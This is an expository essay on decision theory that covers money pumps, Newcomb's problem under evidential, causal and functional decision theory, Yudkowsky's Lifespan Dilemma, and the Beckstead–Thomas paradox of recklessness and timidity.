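# Blackmail and the Lifespan Dilemma: what two kinds of exploitation show about rational choice

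## What it means for a decision rule to be exploitable

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what will follow from each choice. Its main proposals are rules that pick out an act based on what the agent wants and believes. Philosophers test these rules with thought experiments, and a rule looks bad if it is exploitable, meaning that someone who knows an agent follows it can lead the agent into a loss that other behaviour would have avoided. An agent that follows such a rule is also called exploitable.

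Two families of such thought experiments are much debated. In the Lifespan Dilemma, an agent accepts a long series of trades that each look excellent and ends up almost certain to die within the hour. In the blackmail cases, someone who can predict the agent's behavior uses the prediction to make money.

### Expected utility, bounded and unbounded

A gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function gives every outcome a number, in such a way that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average of these numbers. That average is the gamble's expected utility:

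EU(X) = Σ P(outcome in X) × u(outcome)

Suppose an agent assigns utility 0 to a week at home, 6 to a week at the seaside and 10 to a week in the mountains. A gamble with a 70% chance of the mountains and a 30% chance of home has expected utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent prefers it to a certain week at the seaside. If the chance of the mountains falls to 50%, the gamble's expected utility is 5 and the agent prefers the seaside. At 60% the agent is indifferent, and the 6 means only this. The utilities measure how much risk the agent will take to get one thing rather than another, not how much pleasure each would bring.

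In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) works from four axioms that together entail that an agent's preferences fit this pattern, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers (independence). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some mixture of A and C to B, and prefers B to some other mixture of A and C (continuity).

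None of this limits how large utilities can get. A utility function is bounded if no outcome is worth more than some fixed number, and unbounded if for every outcome there is another worth at least twice as much. Scoring a life at one point per year gives an unbounded function, since for any life there is one twice as long. Scoring a life of n years at n/(n + 100) gives a bounded one. A life of 100 years is then worth 0.5, 900 years 0.9, and 9,900 years 0.99, but no life reaches 1.

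The two agents differ when the odds are long. Suppose each can have either a certain century of life or a one-in-a-million chance of a much longer life, with immediate death otherwise. The agent who counts years takes the gamble as soon as the promised life exceeds 100 million years. The bounded agent never takes it, because the gamble is worth at most a millionth however long the promised life, while the century is worth 0.5. Diminishing returns alone do not make a function bounded. An agent who values a life by the base-10 logarithm of its length in years gives 2 to a century, 4 to ten thousand years and 8 to a hundred million, and these values keep rising without limit.

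### Four rules and two boxes

To compute an expected utility, the agent needs the probability of each outcome *if* it performs a given act, and that "if" can be understood in more than one way. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the leading rules as competing interpretations of it. The paper also assumes that utilities are bounded enough to keep every sum finite, so the disagreement below does not depend on astronomically large prizes.

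The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone, or both. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Her forecasts are right 99% of the time. Dollars here stand for utility.

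Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news about how things will turn out. In the notation of Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the agent picks the act a that maximises

E(U | A = a)

which is the average utility among the cases where the agent does a. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The evidential agent takes one box, and would do so with a far worse predictor: anything above 50.05% accuracy is enough.

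Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The agent maximises

E(U(a))

where U(a) is the utility that would result if something reached in from outside and set the act to a, leaving everything that a does not cause as it was. The contents of the opaque box are among the things left alone. Write p for the agent's probability that the box is full. One box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two boxes win by a thousand dollars whatever p is, so the causal agent takes both, and usually finds the opaque one empty.

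In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus on which of them is right. Neal argues for taking two boxes in any version that someone could actually stage, where the predictor relies on statistical patterns in how people choose. But Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, in which case she could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and CDT itself would lead her to take one box.

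Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule of choosing as if setting the output of one's decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must agree if someone enters the same sum. The agent maximises

E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's beliefs, G its map of what depends on what, and x its observations. The "do" operation sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates only what depends on it. A causal agent applies this operation to its physical act, while a functional agent applies it to the output of its decision procedure. The prediction depends on that output, so it changes too, and the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, as they were for EDT. The weak spot is G, because no one has a general method for working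 out which things in the world depend on a given procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons, and they disagree about the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. On the usual reading of EDT, the agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke, since neither the act nor the decision procedure behind it affects the lesion. Some defenders of EDT answer that an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. This reply may well work, but the same reasoning leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

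The remaining rule changes what the agent chooses between. Under policy selection, also called updateless choice, the agent finds the best complete plan of responses to possible observations, judged before any observation, and then acts on it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out a version due to the computer engineer Wei Dai. A plan f assigns an output to every input the agent might receive, and its value is

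EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of E supposing the agent implements f. Call the plan with the highest value g. On receiving input X, the agent does g(X), and calculates nothing further.

In the original Newcomb problem the agent sees nothing useful before choosing, so a plan amounts to an act, and Dai's version takes one box because the prediction varies with the plan. When both boxes are transparent, a plan can depend on what the agent sees. The predictor now fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees the million and then compares acts gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, so evidential and causal agents both take two. For an agent comparing plans, "take one box if both are full, and both if the large one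 is empty" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while "always take both" is worth $11,000. The policy selector therefore leaves the $1,000 behind when both boxes are full, as does the functional agent.

These last two rules are easy to confuse. Policy selection determines what the options are (plans instead of acts), while FDT determines what varies with the option chosen. Dai's theory has both features, and Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred version of FDT also chooses among plans. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a hybrid that selects plans while counting only their causal effects, and this hybrid fails in one of the blackmail cases.

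### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns the agent to its starting position but with less money. Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, involves a job candidate and a corrupt dean. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank seems worth giving up $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money.

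She starts with contract A. She pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. No utility function could represent her preferences, since u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

One could reply that she should have looked ahead, since if she knows all three offers in advance, she can see where they lead and stop at C. Gustafsson accepts this and changes the order of the offers. The dean first proposes to end the bargaining for a small fee, leaving her with A. If she declines, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if she declines that too, C in exchange for A. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, so at the middle offer she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. Her choice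 at the first offer is therefore between B and A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, she still prefers A, so she pays, even though she could have kept A for free by declining all three offers.

### Losing through trades and losing through prediction

The dean had no private information about what would happen, but knowing the candidate's preferences was enough to guarantee him a profit. A set of bets can also guarantee a profit at an agent's expense, and philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a red horse winning at 40%, of a blue horse winning at 40%, and of one or the other winning at 70%. It will pay 40 cents for a $1 bet on red and 40 cents for a $1 bet on blue, and it will sell a $1 bet on "red or blue" for 70 cents. It pays 80 cents and receives 70, and if either horse wins, it collects $1 and owes $1, so it loses 10 cents however the race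 goes. Each bet is fair by the agent's own odds, but together they guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general formula.

An agent can also lose because someone predicted its response and targeted it for that reason. This requires neither a series of trades nor inconsistent preferences. For example, a swindler might approach only people he expects to pay. Paying may be each victim's best option once he is at her door, but he came because he expected her to pay.

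Newcomb's problem is not exploitation in either sense. The causal agent gets less than the evidential agent, but it arrives with nothing and leaves with $1,000, and no one profits at its expense. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, think this is partly why the case has persuaded so few people, and they construct one in which the agent hands over its own money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Any box he takes therefore has only a 25% chance of holding $3, so he loses 25 cents on average. But a causal buyer reasons that at least one box certainly contains money, so he must give one of them at least a one-half probability of containing it. That makes the box worth at least $1.50 to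 him, so he buys it for $1.

So far the agent loses money only on average. But suppose that on Monday, after the prediction has been made, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The causal agent treats its own Tuesday purchase as something to forecast, expects to lose 25 cents on it, and pays the 20 cents. This loss is certain, results from a sequence of offers known in advance, and depends on the prediction.

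Gustafsson would count this as a fair test only if the exploiter does not rely on knowledge that the agent lacks, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. A predictor seems to have that advantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by having a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over shut, so the seller knows no more about the contents than the buyer does. Most blackmail cases lack this safeguard. How much a loss of either kind proves about the agent's rationality is a separate dispute.

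### Where the cases come from

Both families developed on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this theory first appeared. *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, credits the dilemma to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked from an argument by Dai. Dai meant to refute unbounded utility by pointing out that an agent whose utility grows without limit in length of life must be willing to give up an 80% chance of a very long life for a tiny chance of a sufficiently longer one. In 2009 Yudkowsky noticed that a series of small, attractive trades leads from the first gamble to the second, so anyone who rejects the second gamble has to refuse at least one of the trades.

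In August of that year Dai also posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the origin of updateless choice. Yudkowsky was developing his own "timeless decision theory", a forerunner of FDT, and blackmail was a known difficulty for it. A 2011 list of open problems from the Singularity Institute included finding a version of the theory without its bugs, with blackmail as an example. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Fallenstein wrote the 2014 report, an extended version of a paper for a 2015 conference. The report contains the evidential, counterfactual and retro blackmail cases. In all three, a researcher blackmails a wealthy AI system after obtaining its source code.

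## The Lifespan Dilemma: good trades that end in near-certain death

In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) presents the case as a sales pitch. The buyer begins with a 20% chance of dying within the hour and an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A salesman approaches her on behalf of Omega, a stock character on LessWrong who has enormous power and never lies. For one penny, he offers to replace her 80% chance with a 79.99992% chance of living for 10^(10^(10^10)) years.

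The trade lowers the buyer's survival chance by a millionth of its current value. In exchange, Omega raises her lifespan from L years to 10^L years. The salesman points out how rare such an offer is. A gambler usually risks $1,000 for a chance at about $1,500. Turning $1 into $100 million takes only eight factors of ten, and the visible universe contains about 10^80 quarks, which is eighty factors of ten. This trade multiplies the buyer's lifespan by ten roughly 10^(10^10) times.

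Omega guarantees that she will not run out of memory or other physical resources, and if "years" seems too vague, she can count computing operations instead. Yudkowsky also argues that the extra time would not just be more of the same. If a computer can simulate one mind of a quadrillion bits, then a computer 2^(one quadrillion) times as powerful can simulate every possible mind of that size. Exponentiating a lifespan is therefore like going from having room for one life to having room for every possible life.

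The buyer pays her penny. The salesman then makes the same offer again, this time for free, and goes on making it.

### Counting the trades

The lifespans soon become so long that writing them requires tetration, which is repeated exponentiation. The notation 10^^n stands for a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below it. So 10^^1 is 10, 10^^2 is 10^10 (ten billion), and 10^^3 is 10^(10^10), the lifespan the buyer started with. Each trade adds one more ten to the tower.

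After n trades her survival chance is 0.8 × 0.999999^n. To find when this reaches 1 in 10^1000, set the two equal and take logarithms:

n = (1000 + log₁₀ 0.8) / (−log₁₀ 0.999999) ≈ 2,302,360,798

So it takes about 2.3 billion trades, and the final tower is about 2,302,360,800 tens high, the figure Yudkowsky gives. A chance of 1 in 10^1000 is smaller than the chance of picking one particular quark at random from the visible universe twelve times in a row.

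| Survival chance | Trades needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 79% | about 12,600 |
| 75% | about 64,500 |
| 40% | about 693,000 |
| 1% | about 4.4 million |
| 1 in 10^1000 | about 2.3 billion |

The buyer makes more than 99% of her trades after her chance of surviving the hour has fallen below 1%. Each of these late trades also lowers that chance by less, in absolute terms, than the earlier ones did. The first trade lowers it by 0.00008 percentage points, while a trade made at 1% lowers it by an eightieth of that.

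### Two cents

The buyer is now unhappy. The deals were meant to be permanent, but the salesman offers to exchange her current gamble for an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years if she pays another penny. She accepts with relief and ends up with exactly what she had at the beginning, minus two cents.

He then raises her lifespan to 10^^10 years for free, keeping her survival chance at 80%. Next he makes a new kind of offer. For a penny, he will tetrate the lifespan to 10^^(10^^10) years and multiply her survival chance by 0.9999999999, which would leave it at 79.999999992%.

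This is a far better bargain than any she has seen. That single trade gives her a longer life than the entire first series did, and it lowers her chance of survival by only a ten-thousandth as much as one step in that series. If she refuses, it is hard to see why she accepted 2.3 billion worse offers. But if she accepts, the salesman will make the offer again, and he says he is thinking of taking her chance of survival down to 1/(10^^^20), where ^^^ stands for repeated tetration. After that, he has faster-growing functions and will ask for even smaller reductions in probability. He tells her that anyone who wants to stay off this path has to refuse some particular step.

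### The condition for taking a step

Let death within the hour have utility 0, and let p be the buyer's current chance of surviving. If she keeps her gamble, its expected utility is p × u(now). If she trades, it is p × 0.999999 × u(next). The p cancels, and (leaving aside the penny) she should trade whenever

u(next) > u(now) / 0.999999

The next life only has to be worth about one millionth more than the current one. Her survival chance, p, has dropped out, so it doesn't affect the decision. A trade worth taking when that chance is 80% is still worth taking when it is one in a trillion.

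As her lifespan grows, each one-in-a-million risk puts more years at stake, and one of the early commenters on the post proposed that she should get more careful for this reason. But the expected loss at each step is only a millionth of her current lifespan, while the gain is 10 raised to the power of that lifespan, so the gain always exceeds the loss.

Diminishing returns do not help much either. If the buyer values a life by the base-10 logarithm of its length in years, her starting life is worth 10 billion. (An hour is then worth about −4, but adding 4 to every value would bring that to about 0 without changing the result here.) The next life has to be worth about 10,000,010,000 to make the first trade worthwhile, and it is worth 10^(10^10). Even if she takes the logarithm twice, the trade raises the value of the long life from 10 to 10 billion.

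Some unbounded utility functions grow slowly enough to stop the salesman for a while. Suppose the utility of a life is the height of its tower, so that 10^^3 years are worth 3 points and 10^^4 years are worth 4. Each trade then adds one point. That point is easily worth a millionth of the buyer's survival chance when she has 3 points, but not quite when she has 1,000,000. She therefore stops after about a million trades, with a survival chance of roughly 29%. Omega then switches from exponentiation to tetration, so that each trade turns a life worth m points into one worth 10^^m points, and she starts trading again.

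The same thing happens with any unbounded utility function. By definition, for every life there is another worth at least twice as much, and she needs only a millionth more to accept a trade. If the function grows more slowly, Omega just has to promise longer lives.

One commenter suggested that utility might grow only as fast as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a number as big as the lifespan. That growth is very slow, since a short program can print 10^^(2,302,360,800). Dai replied that his argument still holds, though Omega would have to offer lifespans that grow faster than any computable function for the agent to accept. The thread's example was the busy beaver function, which gives the largest number that any program of a given length can print before halting. The commenter asked how Omega could convince anyone that such numbers were big enough to be worth the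 risk. The reply was that an agent who cannot be convinced has, in effect, a bounded utility function.

### What a bound does

Suppose that no life is worth more than some number B. The buyer only accepts trades that raise her expected utility, which starts at 0.8 × u(start). With a survival chance of p, her expected utility can be at most p × B. So however many trades she accepts, and whatever Omega promises her,

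p ≥ 0.8 × u(start) / B

If her starting life is worth 0.9B, the floor is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. She can make at most about 105,000 trades before reaching it, since 0.999999^105,360 is about 0.9. She would make that many only if Omega always offered the smallest improvement she would accept. If the first exponentiation raises the value of her life nearly to B, she has almost nothing left to gain and stops after a trade or two.

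Many bounded agents would refuse the first trade. For example, an agent who scores a life of n years at n/(n + 100) won't give up a millionth of its survival chance for any longer life once its lifespan reaches about 100 million years, and the buyer's opening lifespan is incomparably longer than that. One commenter reached the same conclusion through economics. Economists often value a stream of future benefits by discounting each year relative to the one before, so even an endless life has a finite present value. If every year is worth 1 at the time and each is discounted by 1% relative to the last, living forever is worth 100 today. A life of 10^(10^10) years is also worth very nearly 100, so the salesman can't offer a longer life that is worth the added risk of death.

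But a bound protects the buyer only if her starting life is already worth a good fraction of the best possible one. If her starting life is worth only a thousandth of B, the floor falls to 0.08%. If B is 10^1000 times the value of her starting life, the floor is lower than the chance she ended up with, and she could accept every trade in the series without contradicting herself. A buyer who values her starting life highly enough to be protected must also be nearly indifferent to enormous further gains.

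### Accepting every step and rejecting the result

The buyer who lost two cents accepted each of 2.3 billion trades and then paid to undo them all. She preferred each gamble to the one before it, but preferred the first to the last. Her preferences form a cycle, like those of Gustafsson's job candidate, and the salesman gets her money for the same reason the dean got the candidate's.

A consistent maximiser of unbounded utility would instead turn down the salesman's offer to sell her the original gamble back for a penny, and would do so even if he offered to pay her. Suppose she values lifespan by its logarithm. The original gamble gives her an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 billion, or 8 billion. After the last trade, her expected utility is the logarithm of 10^^(2,302,360,800), divided by 10^1000. Taking the logarithm removes one ten from the tower, and dividing by 10^1000 makes no visible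 difference to a number that size, so the result is still far larger than 8 billion.

So she never trades her way back to where she started, and the dilemma is not a money pump against her. She has spent one penny in total. She will almost certainly be dead within the hour, but this isn't a guaranteed loss, because she has some chance of living for 10^^(2,302,360,800) years. Declining a trade would not have been better by her own standards, so anyone who thinks she has gone wrong has to object to those standards.

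The usual charge against them is fanaticism, also called recklessness, which means preferring an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain to any sure good. The finite chain shows that this agent is a fanatic, but not that she can be made to lose for certain. That possibility arises only with an endless series of offers. The two charges are easy to confuse, especially in Yudkowsky's telling, where the buyer loses two cents partway through, as only an inconsistent buyer would.

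steven0461 and Yudkowsky conclude that a person who wants to reject the final gamble without having circular preferences must either bound her utility function or stop maximising expected utility. Many decision theorists now hold that unbounded utilities are irrational, according to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), chiefly because they allow gambles with infinite expected value. Others keep unbounded utilities and look for new ways to rank such gambles.

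### Dai's argument and what the chain adds

In Dai's original argument, the agent trades an 80% chance of a very long life for a 1/(3^^^3) chance of a longer one in a single step. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high. If utility is unbounded in lifespan, then some finite lifespan has more than 0.8 × 3^^^3 times the utility of the very long life, and the agent has to prefer the tiny chance of it.

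The game theorist Robert Aumann had made nearly the same argument earlier. As *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises it, if utilities were unbounded, then for any probability above zero there would be an outcome so good that the agent would give up a long and happy life for that probability of getting it, with immediate death otherwise. The paper accepts that this counts against unbounded utilities but denies that it counts against infinite ones. If a long and happy life already has infinite utility, and nothing is better, the agent would not give it up for a chance at any prize.

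An agent like that would refuse Omega's trades if the opening lifespan counts as long and happy, but it would still be fanatical in other cases. In the paper's example, a patient will die within weeks unless she has an operation, which may give her a long and happy life or kill her immediately. If the long life has infinite utility and the remaining weeks do not, she should choose the operation however small its chance of success, even one in 10^1000.

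In Dai's version, a defender of unbounded utility can simply accept the tiny chance, and an opponent can reject it. Yudkowsky's chain makes rejection harder, because each trade offers a vastly longer life in exchange for giving up a millionth of the current chance of surviving. Dai used the tiny chance of survival at the end of the chain as evidence against unbounded utility, but the appeal of the early trades is evidence in its favour. Yudkowsky, who had not given up on unbounded utility, wrote that the dilemma confused him and that his intuitions got stranger the more he questioned them.

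### Stopping somewhere

The most popular reply in the comments was to take some of the trades and then stop. One commenter expected to stop at a survival chance of around 79%, after about 12,600 trades. Another suggested 75%, arguing that people can feel the difference between 80% and 75%. A third asked why anyone would accept a 78.5% chance but refuse a slightly lower one in return for orders of magnitude more life. The answer was that all preferences are arbitrary somewhere, and that there is nothing wrong with drawing a line.

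This is partly right, but it depends on why the buyer stops. Suppose her rule is to stop at 75% whatever lifespans are on offer. Then she would take a given trade at 80% and refuse the same trade at 75%. The two situations differ only in how much extra chance of death comes with both options, and the independence axiom requires her to ignore that difference. So she isn't maximising expected utility, and she must explain what she is doing instead.

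She might instead stop because the extra years no longer mean much to her. One commenter compared the difference between 10^^4 and 10^^6 years to the difference between a billion dollars and a billion and one. In that case her stopping point follows from what she values, and her utility function is bounded or nearly so.

Another commenter tried to turn the cut-off into a general rule that ignores the best 5% of what might happen and averages the rest. An agent following this rule takes a certain 50 years over a 1% chance of a million years (with death in 20 years otherwise), because the million-year outcome falls entirely within the ignored 5%. But it takes a 10% chance of 19,000 years (with immediate death otherwise) over a certain 500 years, because it values the gamble at 5/95 × 19,000 = 1,000 years.

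The rule eventually stops the trades. If the buyer values all years equally, though, the salesman's promises outweigh her losses as long as her survival chance stays above 5%, so she makes about 2.8 million trades and ends up with a 95% chance of dying within the hour. The commenter also noticed that an agent following the rule makes inconsistent choices about money. Starting with $100, it would accept a bet with a 10% chance of multiplying its money by 100 and a 90% chance of losing it all, and if it won, it would accept the same bet again. Together the bets amount to a 1% chance of $1,000,000, which the agent would refuse if offered it directly. The proposed repair was to apply the rule to a whole plan of choices rather than to each choice separately.

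A stronger version of the reply gives death an infinite penalty, so that no lifespan can make up for any added risk of dying. Other commenters pointed out that people accept small risks of death whenever they cross a road. The buyer also dies eventually in every outcome, so the penalty would have to apply to dying soon but not to dying after 10^(10^10) years.

### Doubting Omega

Several commenters did not believe Omega's promises. One asked how Omega had tested the technique and whether earlier customers could be questioned. Another imagined the buyer asking for a hundred-millionth of the promised years as a free sample, to show that Omega could deliver the rest. In a more technical version of the objection, a person with a finite brain and a finite history could never collect enough evidence to be certain of such promises. If she saw a godlike being perform apparent miracles, she should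 more readily conclude that her brain was malfunctioning than that the promises were certain.

Doubting Omega doesn't answer the dilemma as stated, because the story stipulates that Omega is reliable. A critic on the thread compared it to solving the puzzle of the fox, the goose and the bag of grain by looking for a second boat. Even if doubt is allowed, it protects the buyer only if it grows as fast as the promises do. Suppose she gives Omega only a 1% chance of keeping its word, and expects to die at once if it doesn't. The next life then has to be worth about 100 times as much as the current one, instead of a millionth more. With logarithmic utility, she should still accept the first trade, which takes her from 10 billion years to 10^(10^10). Whether doubt should grow as fast as the promises is the central question in Pascal's mugging.

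### Taking the deal

Some commenters accepted the conclusion of the arithmetic. One found it perfectly reasonable, and another advised taking the deal quickly, before the seller changed his mind. A third saw no way to refuse without reaching insane conclusions elsewhere, and decided that the offer was highly counterintuitive but not a scam.

Two others, AdeleneDawner and gwern, made this easier to accept by assuming the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The buyer is then certain to survive in some branch. In one version, 99 of 100 copies die and the survivor receives 1,000 lifetimes' worth of computing power. It spends 100 of these on running itself and simulating the 99 who died, so everyone is better off. This works only if the risk is quantum in a way that leaves some copies alive. Another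 commenter objected that the gamble might instead be between a large chance that every copy dies and a small chance that every copy lives. If every copy died, no one would be left to run the simulations.

Those who take the deal usually explain their remaining reluctance as scope insensitivity, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the size of a number. Yudkowsky gives the same diagnosis for Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, a related puzzle in which a series of apparent improvements leads from a small population of very happy people to a huge one whose lives are barely worth living. But scope insensitivity can distort the buyer's judgement in either direction. She cannot feel how much longer 10^^(2,302,360,800) years is than 10^(10^10), which may make her too reluctant to accept the final gamble. She also cannot feel a one-in-a-million risk of death, which may make her too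 willing to accept each step.

A commenter called pengvado doubted that the dilemma could settle what to value. If someone values longer life without limit, adopting a bounded utility function would only make her pursue something other than what she wanted. Critics replied that absurd consequences are a good reason to reconsider one's values, and pengvado partly agreed. But the absurd consequence follows from both the utility function and the rule of maximising its expected value, and pengvado suspected that the rule might be the one to change, though he had no replacement to propose.

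## The deathbed tickets: three ways to answer the chain, and what each costs

Replacing expected utility maximisation, as pengvado suggested, does not solve the problem for Omega's buyer. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of ranking gambles faces the same difficulty, whether or not it multiplies probabilities by utilities.

In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives 10 years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. She accepts, and he offers 100 years at 99.9% of that chance, and so on. After an hour she has made 50,000 trades, and she dies that night.

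| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

The devil is much less generous than Omega. An agent who valued a ticket by the number of digits in its count of years would stop after about 1,000 trades, though the devil, like Omega, could get her to resume by promising more. The exact numbers don't matter, as long as he can raise the prize enough to make each small cut in probability look worthwhile.

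### Why one of the three must hold

Beckstead and Thomas define three properties that a theory of the value of gambles might have.

- It is reckless if, for any payoff x and any chance p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for sure.
- It is timid if, however small a cut in probability one considers, there is some payoff and some chance of getting it for which no larger payoff makes up for the cut.
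- It is non-transitive if it ranks some A above B, and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

Every theory has at least one of these properties. The proof is easiest to follow in an earlier draft of *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020), where each cut is a fixed percentage.

1. Suppose a theory is not timid. Then there is some percentage, say 0.1%, such that a large enough payoff always makes up for a cut of that size, whatever the agent has now.
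2. Start with one year for sure. By step 1, a 99.9% chance of some longer life is better. By step 1 again, 99.9% of that chance of some still longer life is better than that.
3. Each cut multiplies the chance by 0.999, so enough cuts bring it below any target. It takes 27,618 of them to get below one in a trillion.
4. If the theory is transitive, the last gamble is better than the first. Raising its chance back up to exactly one in a trillion only improves it. So a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite life is better than a year for sure.

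The same steps work for any starting payoff and any target, so a theory that is neither timid nor non-transitive is reckless.

The chain depends mostly on Step 1, which keeps the size of the cut fixed. If the agent instead accepts a cut of 0.1%, then 0.01%, then 0.001%, and so on, she can trade forever and lose only about 0.11% in all. An agent with bounded utility can behave like this. As long as the utility of her life is below the bound, she would always accept some cut for a better life, but the acceptable cuts shrink as she gets closer to the bound. She is still timid by the definition above, since she eventually refuses a cut of any fixed percentage.

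For an agent who maximises expected utility, being reckless about a good means having unbounded utility in it, and being timid means having bounded utility in it. Ordinary risk aversion makes little difference. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, the agent adjusts each probability by a function r that expresses her attitude to risk, so a chance p of y is worth r(p) × u(y). If r squares probabilities, she treats one in a million as one in a trillion. Multiplying the prize's utility by a further million makes up for this, so she is as reckless as before.

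### Accepting the long odds

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts the reckless answer. In its main example, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. This research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Someone who ranks options by expected value funds the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

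Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong but doesn't trust it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. Jurors are as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence has a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when the chance is one in a million. Many people rate an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. These findings are a fair reason to doubt our recoil from the final ticket, but they also cast doubt on the intuition that each trade is good, because people who treat 1% as nothing will also find the devil's 0.1% cuts harmless.

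A more direct argument concerns scale. If one gamble is better than another, Wilkinson argues, it should still be better when every prize in both is multiplied by the same number. Now suppose that no prize, however large, makes a chance ε better than some sure good v. There are two possibilities:

- A chance ε of something big does beat a smaller sure good. Multiplying all the prizes then reverses the ranking.
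- A chance ε of something big beats no sure good at all, however slight. Then somewhere between ε and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one beats even a trifle at the higher one.

The bounded agent from earlier, who scores a life of n years at n/(n + 100), is in the first position. She would trade a sure half hour of life for a one-in-a-million chance of a few centuries, but no lifespan is long enough for her to trade a sure century for a chance that small.

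A defender of the bound might see nothing absurd in that, since a century matters more than half an hour. Wilkinson would partly agree. The argument is about moral value and assumes that each extra happy life adds as much as the last, but Wilkinson allows that an agent may value the first dollar or the first apple more than the hundredth. Omega's buyer has to decide whether years of her own life are like apples in this respect, and the argument from scale can't settle that for her.

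Bradley Monton rejects fanaticism because we only live once. He argues that maximising expected value does well over enough repetitions, but that nobody lives long enough for gambles at such odds to pay off. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so some of their fanatical choices will eventually succeed. But Wilkinson concedes that Monton's point looks reasonable for someone choosing only how long she herself will live. So this defence of fanaticism, too, is weakest in the Lifespan Dilemma.

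### Distant galaxies and the Indus Valley

Two more ambitious arguments for recklessness start from the idea that events we can't affect shouldn't change what we ought to do. In one, from Beckstead and Thomas, a first project has a chance p of creating N happy lives, and a second has a chance q of creating n. Let p be more than a trillion times q, and N a trillion times n. The first project is obviously better. Now suppose a distant galaxy, which neither project can influence, will contain n happy lives in exactly the cases where the first project succeeds.

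| | Chance p | Chance q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project | N | 0 | 0 |
| Second project | 0 | n | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| First project plus galaxy | N + n | 0 | 0 |
| Second project plus galaxy | n | n | 0 |

In total, the second project gives a chance p + q of n lives, and the first gives a very slightly smaller chance, p, of a vastly larger number. For some values of p, q and n, a timid agent won't accept the smaller chance, however many more lives the first project offers. A population he can neither help nor harm therefore keeps him from ranking the first project above the second.

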